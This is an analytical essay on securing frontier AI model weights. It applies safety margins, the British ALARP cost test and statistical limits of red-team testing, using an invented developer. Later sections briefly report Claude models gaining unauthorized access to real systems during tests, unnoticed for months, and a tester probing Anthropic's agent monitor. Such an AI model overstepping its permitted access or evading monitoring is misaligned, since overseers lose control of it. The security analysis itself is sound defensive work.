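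Stacking also distorts priorities. If analysts use pessimistic figures for criminals and realistic ones for states, the developer may spend too much on defending against criminals and too little on defending against states. The NRC warns of the same effect when operators combine detailed analyses of some hazards with deliberately pessimistic analyses of others. Pessimistic values for the listed inputs also don't account for a route that the list omits, which is one reason Ord and colleagues say conservative estimates are not enough.

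### One visible margin

A better approach is to use realistic estimates throughout, calculate the mean, and apply a single margin at the end, where anyone can see how large it is. This approach has to work despite wide uncertainty, model error and biased analysts.

Requiring four times the mean estimate to be within the limit works well even when uncertainty is wide. If the estimate is lognormal, its 95th percentile is never more than about 3.9 times its mean, so a developer that meets this requirement also meets the 95th-percentile test. For other distributions, the requirement ensures only that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 25%.

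Multiplying a very small estimate gives poor protection against model error, because the result is usually still small. Four times the model's 0.1% is 0.4%, which is well within the limit, although the total including model error is 1.1%. Hansson notes that some fields add a margin instead, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. This kind of margin is appropriate for model error, because the extra risk stays the same however low the estimate falls.

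Biased analysts can defeat either kind of margin. If they know that a factor of four will be applied and reduce each of five inputs by a quarter, they shrink the estimate to 0.75⁵, or 24%, of its proper value and cancel the whole factor. A margin can't prevent this, so people outside the team need to check the inputs.

The advice therefore still holds, with two changes. The developer should subtract the margin from the limit instead of multiplying the estimate, and someone other than the analysts should judge whether the margin is large enough.

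### Margins in AI safety frameworks

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires an "appropriate" safety margin but doesn't set its size. The margin must take several things into account, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments is the most useful of them for setting a number. If a developer's past forecasts of break-ins averaged half the true number, the developer has a reason to double its next forecast. Developers must also describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, so the Office can at least ask why a margin is the size it is. The report must also include the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for going ahead would no longer hold.

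Companies' own margins mostly concern what a model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning that a model may reach a dangerous capability before the next full assessment. Google calls this margin a "safety buffer" and may test more often if models improve too quickly for it, but the framework doesn't say how wide it is. The buffer also wouldn't correct an error in the estimated probability of theft. Google can judge its security adequate if, for example, it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, but the security of all those models could be too weak.

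METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, also asks for "appropriate safety margins" in its template for companies writing such frameworks. A margin without a number is hard to defend when a launch is approaching, because nobody can show that it has shrunk. Stelling and colleagues think thresholds should include margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. None of the twelve companies they rated had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below its stated tolerance.

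### Writing the rule before seeing the estimate

If the invented developer's executives first learn that the median passes and the mean fails, they will probably find good reasons to prefer the median. Ord and colleagues describe a similar bias among scientists, who tend to reach the answer they want when they have it in mind while building a model. The board should therefore choose the number, the margin and the judge before anyone starts estimating. Its rule might read:

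> We are within our limit of 0.01 thefts a year only if the mean estimate is 0.005 or less. We hold back the other 0.005 for errors in the model. Reviewers who did not build the model must write down the chance that it is unsound and the theft rate in that case. The product of the two must not exceed 0.005. Nobody may change these figures, or the method of combining experts' estimates, once the experts have begun estimating.

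The rule names reviewers from outside the modeling team because companies often leave the choice of reviewers open. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that even the newer frameworks sometimes lack independent audits and clear authority to decide.

The developer fails this rule in two ways. Its mean of 0.0133 is more than two and a half times the permitted 0.005. And if the reviewers put the chance that the model is unsound at 5%, and the theft rate in that case at 0.2 a year, the product is 0.01, twice the amount held back. Fixing the first problem would require stronger defenses. For the second, the developer could try to convince the reviewers that the chance of a flaw is only 2.5%, but the error rates in other fields make that hard to believe. It would probably do better to add safeguards that work even if the model is wrong. If those cut the theft rate in that case to 0.05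 a year, the product would stay within the amount held back even if the reviewers put the chance of a flaw at 10%.

The rule also affects the security team's target attack-success probabilities of 0.025%, 0.4% and 2.5% for its three classes of attacker. Together, these targets use up the whole 0.01 limit and leave no margin, so the defenses must at least meet them.

A mean of 0.0051 also fails, even though it is only slightly over the limit. The executives may have a good argument for an exception, but an exception would loosen the limit, so it needs the outside panel's consent and takes effect only after six months.

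## Deciding which controls are required

Suppose the invented developer strengthens its defenses until the mean estimate plus the allowance for model errors equals its limit of 0.010 thefts a year. The security team then proposes a further measure that would cut the total to 0.006 and cost $60 million a year. The developer already meets its limit, so the board needs another basis for deciding whether to buy the measure.

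The board could compare the measure's cost with its benefit. The measure would prevent 0.004 thefts a year. Using the earlier loss figures, an average theft costs $8.2 billion, so the benefit is $32.8 million a year. The measure costs 1.8 times that amount. The board would reject it under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but a British safety regulator would probably expect the board to pay for it.

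### "Reasonably practicable"

British law requires employers to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The standard reading of the phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine operator had to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The operator has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only after showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

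Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes this to mean that the law favors safety. The employer has to prove that a measure isn't worth taking, and must do more than show that its cost somewhat exceeds its benefit. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant. In two extreme examples, HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but that spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

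HSE combines this duty with three regions of risk. It first set them out for nuclear power stations (HSE, 1988), after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, and later extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

| Region | One person's yearly risk of death from the activity | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
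| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two boundaries | The operator must take every further measure whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The legal duty remains, but regulators don't usually press for more |

The invented developer needs an upper and a lower boundary for the risk of an attack that kills many people. The upper boundary is the board's tolerance of one catastrophe in 10,000 years. The developer could take the lower one from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, which covered chemical sites and assumed a lower boundary one hundredth of the upper one for accidents with many deaths. The developer's risk would then be broadly acceptable only at 0.0001 thefts a year or fewer. At 0.010 thefts a year, it is at the top of the middle region between the two boundaries.

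The duty to reduce a risk is separate from the limit on how much risk is acceptable. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that an operator can do everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk. So a developer that has installed every reasonably practicable control and still expects a theft every ten years can't cite ALARP as a reason to keep its weights.

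### Good practice first

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. HSE's inspectors start by asking whether the employer follows relevant good practice, meaning controls that HSE recognizes as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. An employer that prefers other controls has to show that they work at least as well. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* doesn't allow a company to use a cost-benefit analysis to justify falling short of good practice, so an AI developer under this regime couldn't use one to defend a lack of two-factor login.

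Next, the operator lists what else it could do. The withdrawn chemical-site guidance reduced this stage to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" ONR expects operators to begin with the safest option. It prefers eliminating a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. An AI developer that followed this order would first ask whether it needs to keep the weights at all, then whether it could store fewer copies, and only then what locks and alarms to put around each copy. If several combinations of measures pass the cost test, HSE requires the operator to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

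Operators can also abuse good practice by following only the convenient parts. UKOPA (2025), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, describes an implicit assumption that the risk from a pipeline built to recognized codes is already ALARP. Operators calculate the remaining risk where a pipeline departs from the code, and UKOPA warns them against cherry-picking. A developer could make the same mistake with RAND's security levels by installing the cheaper half of the SL4 measures and describing itself as close to SL4.

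There is little good practice to follow at the higher security levels. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For a new technology, HSE advises following existing good practice as far as it applies, then comparing the cost and benefit of each further measure.

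Other developers' practice is a poor guide to which controls are required. HSE warns that even a universal practice may fall short of what the law requires. It also says that a stricter standard doesn't bind an industry just because a few companies have adopted it. If one AI developer built an SL5 data center, its competitors could therefore wait to follow until a regulator had evaluated and recognized the design. No regulator yet has that job for model weights, which is probably a bigger obstacle to using ALARP for AI than any of the calculations.

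Borrowing good practice from another field can also go wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), commissioned by the British government, describes how some inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) challenged a proven Japanese reactor design by citing a 30-centimeter lifting limit from Sizewell B, a fundamentally different reactor. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 meters long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken a great deal of time and money. Security rules written for buildings where people read secret documents may likewise be an imperfect guide for AI data centers.

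### How much is "gross"

A disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit that a measure must reach before the operator may refuse it. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor and relies on rules of thumb. It told the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s that the factor might be up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which guides inspectors of hazardous sites, sets a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. Inspectors use their judgment between these points.

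The guidance for inspectors gives a factor of 10 as a minimum, but HSE's checklist says a higher factor is unlikely even for a chemical explosion that kills 20 people. UKOPA's slides treat 10 as the default, saying that a lower factor needs robust justification.

The invented developer is exactly at the boundary, so a factor of about 10 applies. It would have to buy the proposed measure at any price up to $328 million a year, and the measure costs $60 million. The measure would be required even with a factor of 2, the rule of thumb for low risks to the public.

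The spending this requires is limited. Preventing every remaining theft would be worth $82 million a year, so at a factor of 10 the developer would never have to spend more than $820 million a year on further measures. This limit falls with the theft rate, because there is less theft left to prevent and the factor falls too.

The sums can be small when the accident is rare. In the checklist's example, an explosion at a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 in avoided deaths and injuries. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

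### Whose losses count

The developer itself would lose only about $1 billion from a theft. If it counts only this loss, the benefit of the measure falls to $4 million a year, and the same $60 million cost is 15 times the benefit.

| Losses counted (invented figures) | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Required at a factor of 1? | At 2? | At 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, $8.2 billion per theft | $32.8 million | 1.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
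| The developer's own, $1 billion per theft | $4 million | 15 | No | No | No |

The choice of whose losses to count therefore matters more here than the choice between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10. Under HSE's checklist, the benefits include reduced risk to workers, the public and the wider community, while the costs are only those the company bears. Savings to the company reduce the cost, so the developer subtracts its own $4 million saving from the $60 million and compares the remaining $56 million with the $28.8 million benefit to everyone else. The ratio rises slightly, to 1.9, so a factor of 2 still requires the measure.

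A developer that is free to choose has little reason to count outsiders' losses. Its shareholders would pay $56 million a year, after savings, to protect other people, while a competitor that didn't could spend that money on chips. Nevo expects companies to underinvest in security for both reasons, since they bear only a fraction of the potential harm and any company that spends heavily when others don't puts itself at a disadvantage. Both problems would remain even with better information about thieves, but a rule requiring every developer to count outsiders' losses would address them.

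### Starting from a budget

Companies often begin by asking how much to spend on security in total. The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let v be the chance of a breach with no extra spending, L the loss from a breach, and S(z, v) the chance of a breach after the company spends z. The company chooses the z that maximizes

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

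Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. For two broad families of S, they found that the best z never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss v × L.

A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose every extra dollar removes the same fraction k of the remaining risk, so that S = v × exp(−kz). The best amount to spend is then ln(kvL) ÷ k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(u) ÷ u, where u = kvL. That share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when u = e. The 37% is therefore a maximum, and a company should spend less if security spending reduces risk very little, or if it reduces risk so much that a small amount is enough.

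Before its new controls, the invented developer expected losses of about $2 billion a year, which gives a ceiling of about $720 million. If it counted only its own losses, the ceiling would be $88 million.

Neither budget would necessarily bring the developer's theft rate within its limit, because Gordon and Loeb's formula gives the most profitable level of security and the limit was set for reasons other than profit. In the simple case, spending the full $720 million would cut the rate from 0.24 to 0.088, almost nine times the limit of 0.010. Reaching the limit would take about $2.3 billion a year, more than the entire expected loss.

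The 37% ceiling also depends on the shape of S. Kjell Hausken, an economist, showed in 2006 that it fails for other plausible curves. If security does almost nothing until it is nearly complete, a company may have to spend close to its whole expected loss before it gets much benefit, and may still come out ahead. Isolating a network works like this, since one forgotten internet connection can undo most of the protection. The model also treats the threat as fixed, so it leaves out how thieves might respond to the defenses.

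Another method is to rank controls by cost per theft prevented and buy the cheapest first. The proposed measure costs $60 million and prevents 0.004 thefts a year, or $15 billion per theft. This ranking doesn't require an estimate of what a theft costs, which helps when that estimate is so weak. But it doesn't show where to stop unless someone has already fixed the budget or put a value on preventing a theft. HSE's inspectors use such a value for deaths, comparing the cost of preventing one with roughly £1 million.

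A list of required controls needs no probability estimates, and an inspector can check compliance in an afternoon. But a developer facing ten times as many thieves as other developers has to install only the same controls, and has no reason to look for more once it has finished. Under ALARP, such a list is the minimum and the calculation is used only for controls beyond it, which is a sensible way to use the list.

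### Controls that only work together

All these methods become unreliable if the developer judges its controls one at a time. Suppose the $60 million measure is really two $30 million measures, each closing one of two equally easy routes to the weights. A thief who finds one route closed will take the other, so either measure alone prevents nothing and the board would refuse both. Together they prevent 0.004 thefts a year, and at a factor of 2 the board has to buy them. HSE and ONR both expect operators to consider combinations of measures for reasons like this.

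A bundle can also pass when it includes a control that would fail on its own. Suppose a $10 million control prevents 0.0035 thefts a year and a $200 million control prevents another 0.0005. Together they cost 6.4 times their benefit and pass at a factor of 10, but the $200 million control alone costs 49 times its benefit. The developer can catch this by removing each control from the bundle in turn and comparing the savings with the lost benefit. Removing the $200 million control would save far more than the benefit lost. Removing either one of the route-closing measures would save $30 million but lose the whole $32.8 million benefit, so the developer should keep both.

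HSE tells operators to compare every option with the present situation, which causes a different error when controls overlap. Suppose two alarm systems cost $60 million each. Either would cut the theft rate from 0.010 to 0.006 a year, but both together would cut it only to 0.0055 because they mostly catch the same thieves. Each passes on its own, but once the developer has installed one, the other prevents just 0.0005 thefts a year and costs about 15 times its benefit.

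Twenty candidate controls can form more than a million combinations, too many to estimate the theft rate for each. A practical developer would start from a recognized list and then test adding and removing controls, paying most attention to those that guard alternative routes.

### Slower research and the price of the highest levels

An AI developer could fairly count slower research as a cost of security, along with equipment and guards, because HSE lets a company count lasting losses of production and ONR accepts lost profit. Suppose that $20 million of the measure's $60 million cost comes from researchers waiting for approvals, which loses 2% of a research effort that costs $1 billion a year. If the waiting lost 10% instead, the measure would cost $140 million, or 4.3 times its benefit. It would still be required under a factor of 10, but not under a factor of 3.

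That estimate would come largely from the people the measure inconveniences, so someone else has to check it. HSE counts only costs that are necessary for the measure. It also distinguishes lost production from deferred production. Oil that stays in the ground during repairs is still there afterward, so the company may count little more than the interest on the delay. For an AI developer, a three-month delay that only postpones $1 billion of income costs $12.5 million at 5% interest, but the cost is the full $1 billion if a competitor takes all the customers in the meantime. The actual cost will usually be between these two figures, since an AI model loses value with age much faster than oil does.

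Few public estimates cover the cost of the highest security levels. Nevo estimates that full-scale construction of SL5 facilities, which the US government would own and run with private partners, would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, but gives no breakdown. Comparable figures for SL4 are hard to find. Nevo's SL5 figure seems to include the cost of building the data centers themselves. Under HSE's approach, a developer that was going to build a data center anyway would count only the extra cost of making it secure.

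Suppose, for illustration, that SL5 costs an extra $20 billion over ten years, or $2 billion a year before interest. If it cut the invented developer's theft rate from the original 0.24 to 0.010, the benefit would be $1.9 billion a year, nearly equal to the cost. If only the developer's own losses were counted, the cost would be almost nine times the benefit. But a theft rate of 0.24 is far above the developer's limit, and HSE doesn't accept cost-benefit analysis as a justification for an unacceptable risk. Such a developer would have to find the money, share a secure facility with others or give up the weights.

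HSE accepts that a control that is reasonable in a new plant may be too expensive to add to an old one. A developer that omits shielding or thick walls from a data center built this year could later argue, correctly, that adding them would be grossly disproportionate. Regulators who want those features therefore have to ask for them before construction starts.

Developers might also argue that a model will soon be obsolete and isn't worth protecting for long. ONR hears similar arguments about aging reactors, and may accept them if the closing date is irrevocably fixed and, typically, no more than ten years away. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a binding date for deleting the weights.

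### Disputed probabilities and unlimited losses

The $32.8 million benefit depends heavily on the guess that a theft has a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion loss. If the chance were 2%, with the other 3 percentage points moved to $1 billion losses, the average loss would fall to $5.2 billion and the measure would cost 2.9 times its benefit. If the chance were 10%, the average loss would rise to $13.2 billion and the measure would cost 1.1 times its benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure in every case, and a factor of 3 or more would require it in every case. The experts' disagreement would affect the decision only if the factor were about 2.

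A high disproportion factor thus gives some protection against bad estimates. At a factor of 10, the developer would have to buy the measure even if its analysts had overestimated the benefit fivefold. Under HSE's checklist, if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3, a ratio of cost to benefit less than 3 times the disproportion factor isn't a compelling reason to refuse. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would then need a ratio above 30 to make a convincing case. Where serious harm is plausible but the science is too uncertain to rule a measure out, HSE expects operators of hazardous sites to take precautions that look reasonable on their face.

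The opposite objection is that a large enough catastrophe can justify any expense. Suppose an analyst believes that one theft in 1,000 would lead to human extinction, and values 8 billion lives at an illustrative $10 million each. The average loss per theft is then $80 trillion, and preventing 0.004 thefts a year is worth $320 billion a year, before any disproportion factor. Developers would have to adopt every control that worked at all.

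Such a result means the board is using the wrong test. At 0.010 thefts a year, the analyst's belief implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year. The board should decide directly whether to tolerate that risk, and if not, tighten its limit or give up the weights. It can then use the cost comparison for smaller losses. Someone still has to set an arbitrary cutoff for which losses are too large for the comparison, but the board can at least state it openly.

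The board should also avoid adjusting for the same concern twice. HSE raises the factor for high risks partly because people dread accidents that kill many at once, and partly to compensate for imprecise estimates. If the analysts have already inflated their loss figures for those reasons, multiplying by 10 adjusts for them again.

### A test under revision

Britain may soon weaken the rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce says that ALARP sometimes forces risks ever lower for negligible benefit. One of its examples is a target for radiation doses to the public from nuclear sites that is less than a hundredth of the dose the average person in Britain receives anyway. The taskforce wants regulators to presume that a broadly acceptable risk is already ALARP.

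It also wants to replace gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) notes that Britain's highest court called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the law in 2011. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), the new test would consider, among other things, whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity, and could affect every high-hazard industry. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised in March to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, with any changes final by the end of the year. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports an assessment that found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations by late September. In the United States,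 the NRC proposed in July to remove a related standard, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

The complaint about the ratchet is persuasive for very small risks, where another safety measure may save nobody. It is much less persuasive when a developer's risk of causing mass death is close to unacceptable, because HSE's own guidance applies the strongest bias toward safety there. The proposed question about desirable activities is more difficult. HSE's checklist excludes the burdens that safety measures place on outsiders, so it counts a possible victim of an attack but not a patient who waits longer for an AI-designed medicine. A fair test would count both, but it would also give every developer a reason to exaggerate the medical benefits of its next model.

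Governments may soon have to decide how much AI developers must spend on security. Britain's existing duty applies to all employers and protects people outside the company, but the courts would have to decide whether it covers deaths caused by someone with a stolen model. In the United States, senators have discussed a duty of care that would require AI developers to take "reasonable steps" against catastrophe. The invented developer could refuse the $60 million measure if that means only steps worth at least what they cost, but would have to buy it if that means every step whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

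## Showing that the required level has been reached

Suppose the hypothetical developer's head of security tells the board that the company has reached SL5, RAND's level for stopping top-priority attack campaigns by states. The board could ask for a list of the controls in place, the results of test attacks, or a written argument that the controls and test results together meet the target attack-success probabilities.

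| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls present | The developer installed the listed measures, and they worked when the auditor looked | Whether they stop a given attacker |
| Attacks survived in tests | These testers, using these methods, failed | Whether a better attacker would succeed |
| An argued case | Why the controls and tests together support the claimed success probability | Whether the assumptions are true |

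### Controls on a list

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections for its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is the company's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. For example, a second person must approve each request for access to the weights, and the permission soon expires. The company also cited certificates from outside auditors and reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, within the 5 to 10% that its standard anticipated.

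The main advantage of all of this is that an inspector can check it. But certificates and staff numbers measure effort, and an auditor can confirm that a second person approves each request without learning how often a spy could persuade a colleague to approve one. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and expected them to become strict enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so in May 2025 the control was in place but not yet strict enough to do so.

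A control can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that such a failure lasted eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The filters don't protect weights, but an alarm on a weight server could fail in the same way, and an auditor who visits once a year could miss the whole outage. A developer can guard against this by having a program attempt a forbidden copy every day and alert the security team if the attempt succeeds.

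### What clean tests can support

A test campaign is clean if the testers fail to steal the weights. If each campaign has a chance p of success and the campaigns are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The board can rule out any p so high that n clean campaigns would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

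The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up slightly. The approximation is poor for very small n, where the board should use the exact formula.

Three test campaigns without a successful theft support an upper bound of 63% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Top-priority campaigns against the invented developer succeeded 60% of the time before it installed any new controls, so this result can't rule out that the new controls had no effect.

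| Success probability to support | Clean campaigns needed | Cost at RAND's budget ceiling for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for top-priority campaigns | 14 | $14 billion |
| 2.5% for top-priority campaigns (the invented target) | 119 | $119 billion |
| 0.4% for ordinary state operations (the invented target) | 748 | $7.5 billion |
| 0.025% for criminal groups (the invented target) | 11,982 | $12 billion |

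The target for criminals needs the most tests because it is the strictest. AI agents might make thousands of criminal-grade attempts affordable, but copies of one model tend to try the same things, so 10,000 runs may give only as much evidence as far fewer independent tests.

The board's rule for risk estimates uses the mean instead of an upper bound, and it takes fewer tests to show a low mean than an equally low upper bound. If the analysts initially consider every success probability from 0 to 100% equally likely, their mean after n clean campaigns is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which falls to 2.5% after 38. Analysts who started more pessimistic would need more campaigns.

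### Why nobody can run 119 campaigns

Even 38 campaigns are far more than any developer could run. Each could take 1,000 people, a billion dollars and several years. Because the hypothetical developer's estimates expire after four months, the first campaign would be out of date before it ended. No private testing firm has tools that are years ahead of public knowledge. A government that has such tools would be reluctant to use its secret software flaws in a test, because the developer would learn about them and could have them fixed.

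Testers also obey rules that thieves ignore. For example, they can offer an employee a fake bribe but can't threaten the employee's family. If one firm runs all 119 campaigns with the same staff and methods, the campaigns aren't independent, because a route the firm doesn't know about will go untested in every one.

Developers can make the results look better by choosing which ones to report. If each campaign has a 20% chance of success, there is a 4.4% chance that all 14 campaigns in a series will fail. With ten such series, the chance that at least one has no successful campaigns is about 36%, and a developer that published only that series would seem to have reached the required level. The board should therefore require the security team to register each test before it starts.

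If one campaign succeeds, the developer needs 188 campaigns instead of 119 to support the 2.5% figure. It could fix the vulnerability and start counting again, but the earlier unsuccessful attacks tested the defenses as they were before the fix.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They did so as part of a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). The break-in refutes any claim that a small team could not get in at all, but it doesn't measure the chance of theft, because getting into some of a company's systems is much easier than getting out with its weights. A year without a reported break-in would have been much weaker evidence. A company sees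 the reports that hunters send in but can't count the hunters who tried and gave up, so it has no value of n to put in the formula.

Tests are better at finding vulnerabilities than at proving that none remain. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the attacks revealed several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. These findings are useful, even though three weeks of testing could never show that an attacker's probability of success is low.

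### A clean record

A record of no known thefts is also weak evidence that a developer has reached the required level. Even if the developer were certain to detect every theft, it would need about 300 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the theft rate is at most 0.01 a year. If it detected only half of all thefts, it would need about 600 years without detecting one.

A year without a detected theft is only weak evidence that the theft rate has fallen to the permitted level. Suppose the hypothetical board considers two rates equally likely, the old 0.24 thefts a year and the permitted 0.01. If the company would have detected any theft, a year with none detected should raise the board's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 56%. If the company would have detected only half of all thefts, that confidence should rise to only 53%. The real figure may be even lower, because the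 state attackers who account for most of the risk are also the best at hiding.

Recent incidents suggest that developers can be slow to notice problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, citing Anthropic's own account, says the earliest case went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. None of these cases involved weight theft, and a company may monitor its weights much more closely than its test environments. But a developer that relies on its clean record should have to show how quickly it would notice a theft.

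A developer can measure fairly cheaply how often its security team would miss a theft of the weights. Testers could copy out a decoy file as large as the real weights, starting from a different machine each time, while the team works as normal. If the team misses four of ten decoys, the board knows roughly how far it can trust a record of no detected thefts, at least for thieves who are no better at hiding than the testers.

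### Joining the evidence in an argument

The developer can't run enough full campaigns to show that it has reached 2.5%, but it may be able to support that figure with smaller tests. Suppose a thief has to get through four layers of defense. Testers start each test just outside one layer, as if they had already beaten the others, and fail six times out of six at every layer. Those six failures give an upper bound of 39% on the chance of getting through one layer. Multiplying the bounds for all four layers gives 0.39⁴, or about 2.3%, so 24 short tests would support what would otherwise take 119 full campaigns.

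As before, this works only if the layers fail independently. If a campaign has a 5% chance of finding one weakness that defeats all four layers, its success probability is at least 5%, twice the target. The 24 tests can't detect this because each covers only one layer. The developer therefore needs other evidence of independence, such as records showing that different people run each layer, using equipment from different suppliers. The developer could also give testers the keys to one layer to check whether those keys open any of the others.

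Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case. It divides a main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they are enough to support the main claim. Its main advantage is that critics can see which step to attack. Its main weakness is that the company usually writes it, and a fluent author can make a poor assumption look harmless. The invented board's outside reviewers should therefore check the evidence themselves, instead of only reading about it, and try to refute the case.

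Anthropic's May 2025 report provides some of the evidence needed to show that the required level has been reached. It names the attackers it considers, describes six ways they might get at the weights, and matches its controls to the criteria in its standard. It mentions exercises in which testers simulated attacks, and says that outside audits of the initial design led to important suggestions. But it doesn't publish the test results or explain why these controls are enough to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers, so readers have to take that on trust. Anthropic doesn't claim more than this, and writes that it is not declaring "total assurance".

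### At or just below SL3

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report independently.

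Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a serious limitation. Outside assessors can study a company's public documents and question people who have worked there, but they can't check whether an approval system covers every server. They could miss good defenses, but they could just as easily miss exceptions and broken alarms. The objection therefore justifies wanting a better assessment but doesn't suggest that the true level is higher than RAND assessed.

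Accounts of the report differ slightly on the companies' security level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below SL3 in its summary but at or below SL3 in the article. The difference matters because a company at SL3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate, while a company below it may not. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models. A board deciding about one model needs to know how well the company protects that model's weights everywhere it keeps copies.

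Anthropic's documents support part of the rating. RAND includes a single insider among the attackers that SL3 must stop. Anthropic's standard excludes any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The company therefore doesn't claim to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights, and on this point it claims less than SL3 requires.

### What Anthropic's reports claim

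Since February 2026 Anthropic has published regular reports on the risks of its models, each with an appendix on weight security. Readers can compare the February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), with the May 2025 document and with the blogger's account of the August edition.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers covered | Criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, corporate spies, insiders without access to the weights, untargeted state attacks | Most non-state attackers, unsophisticated insiders | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies |
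| Main exclusions | States that target the company, insiders with access | The same | Sophisticated insiders, states with novel attacks |
| Reason for excluding states | The model should add little to their ability to do harm | The company hasn't achieved the security needed | No frontier developer meets that bar |

The February report lists fewer covered attackers, though some of the omissions may be due to summarizing. For example, it no longer mentions untargeted state attacks, but these may still be covered because it excludes only states that specifically target the company.

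The change in the reason for excluding states is more important. In 2025 Anthropic excluded state attackers because it expected tests to confirm that they would gain little from the model. By February 2026 it was excluding them because it couldn't stop them, which made the exclusion an admission of a security weakness. The lists of exclusions barely changed, so comparing them alone would not reveal the new reason.

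The models have also improved while the standard has stayed at ASL-3. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on the August edition, notes that the same protection covers an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model available to customers at the time.

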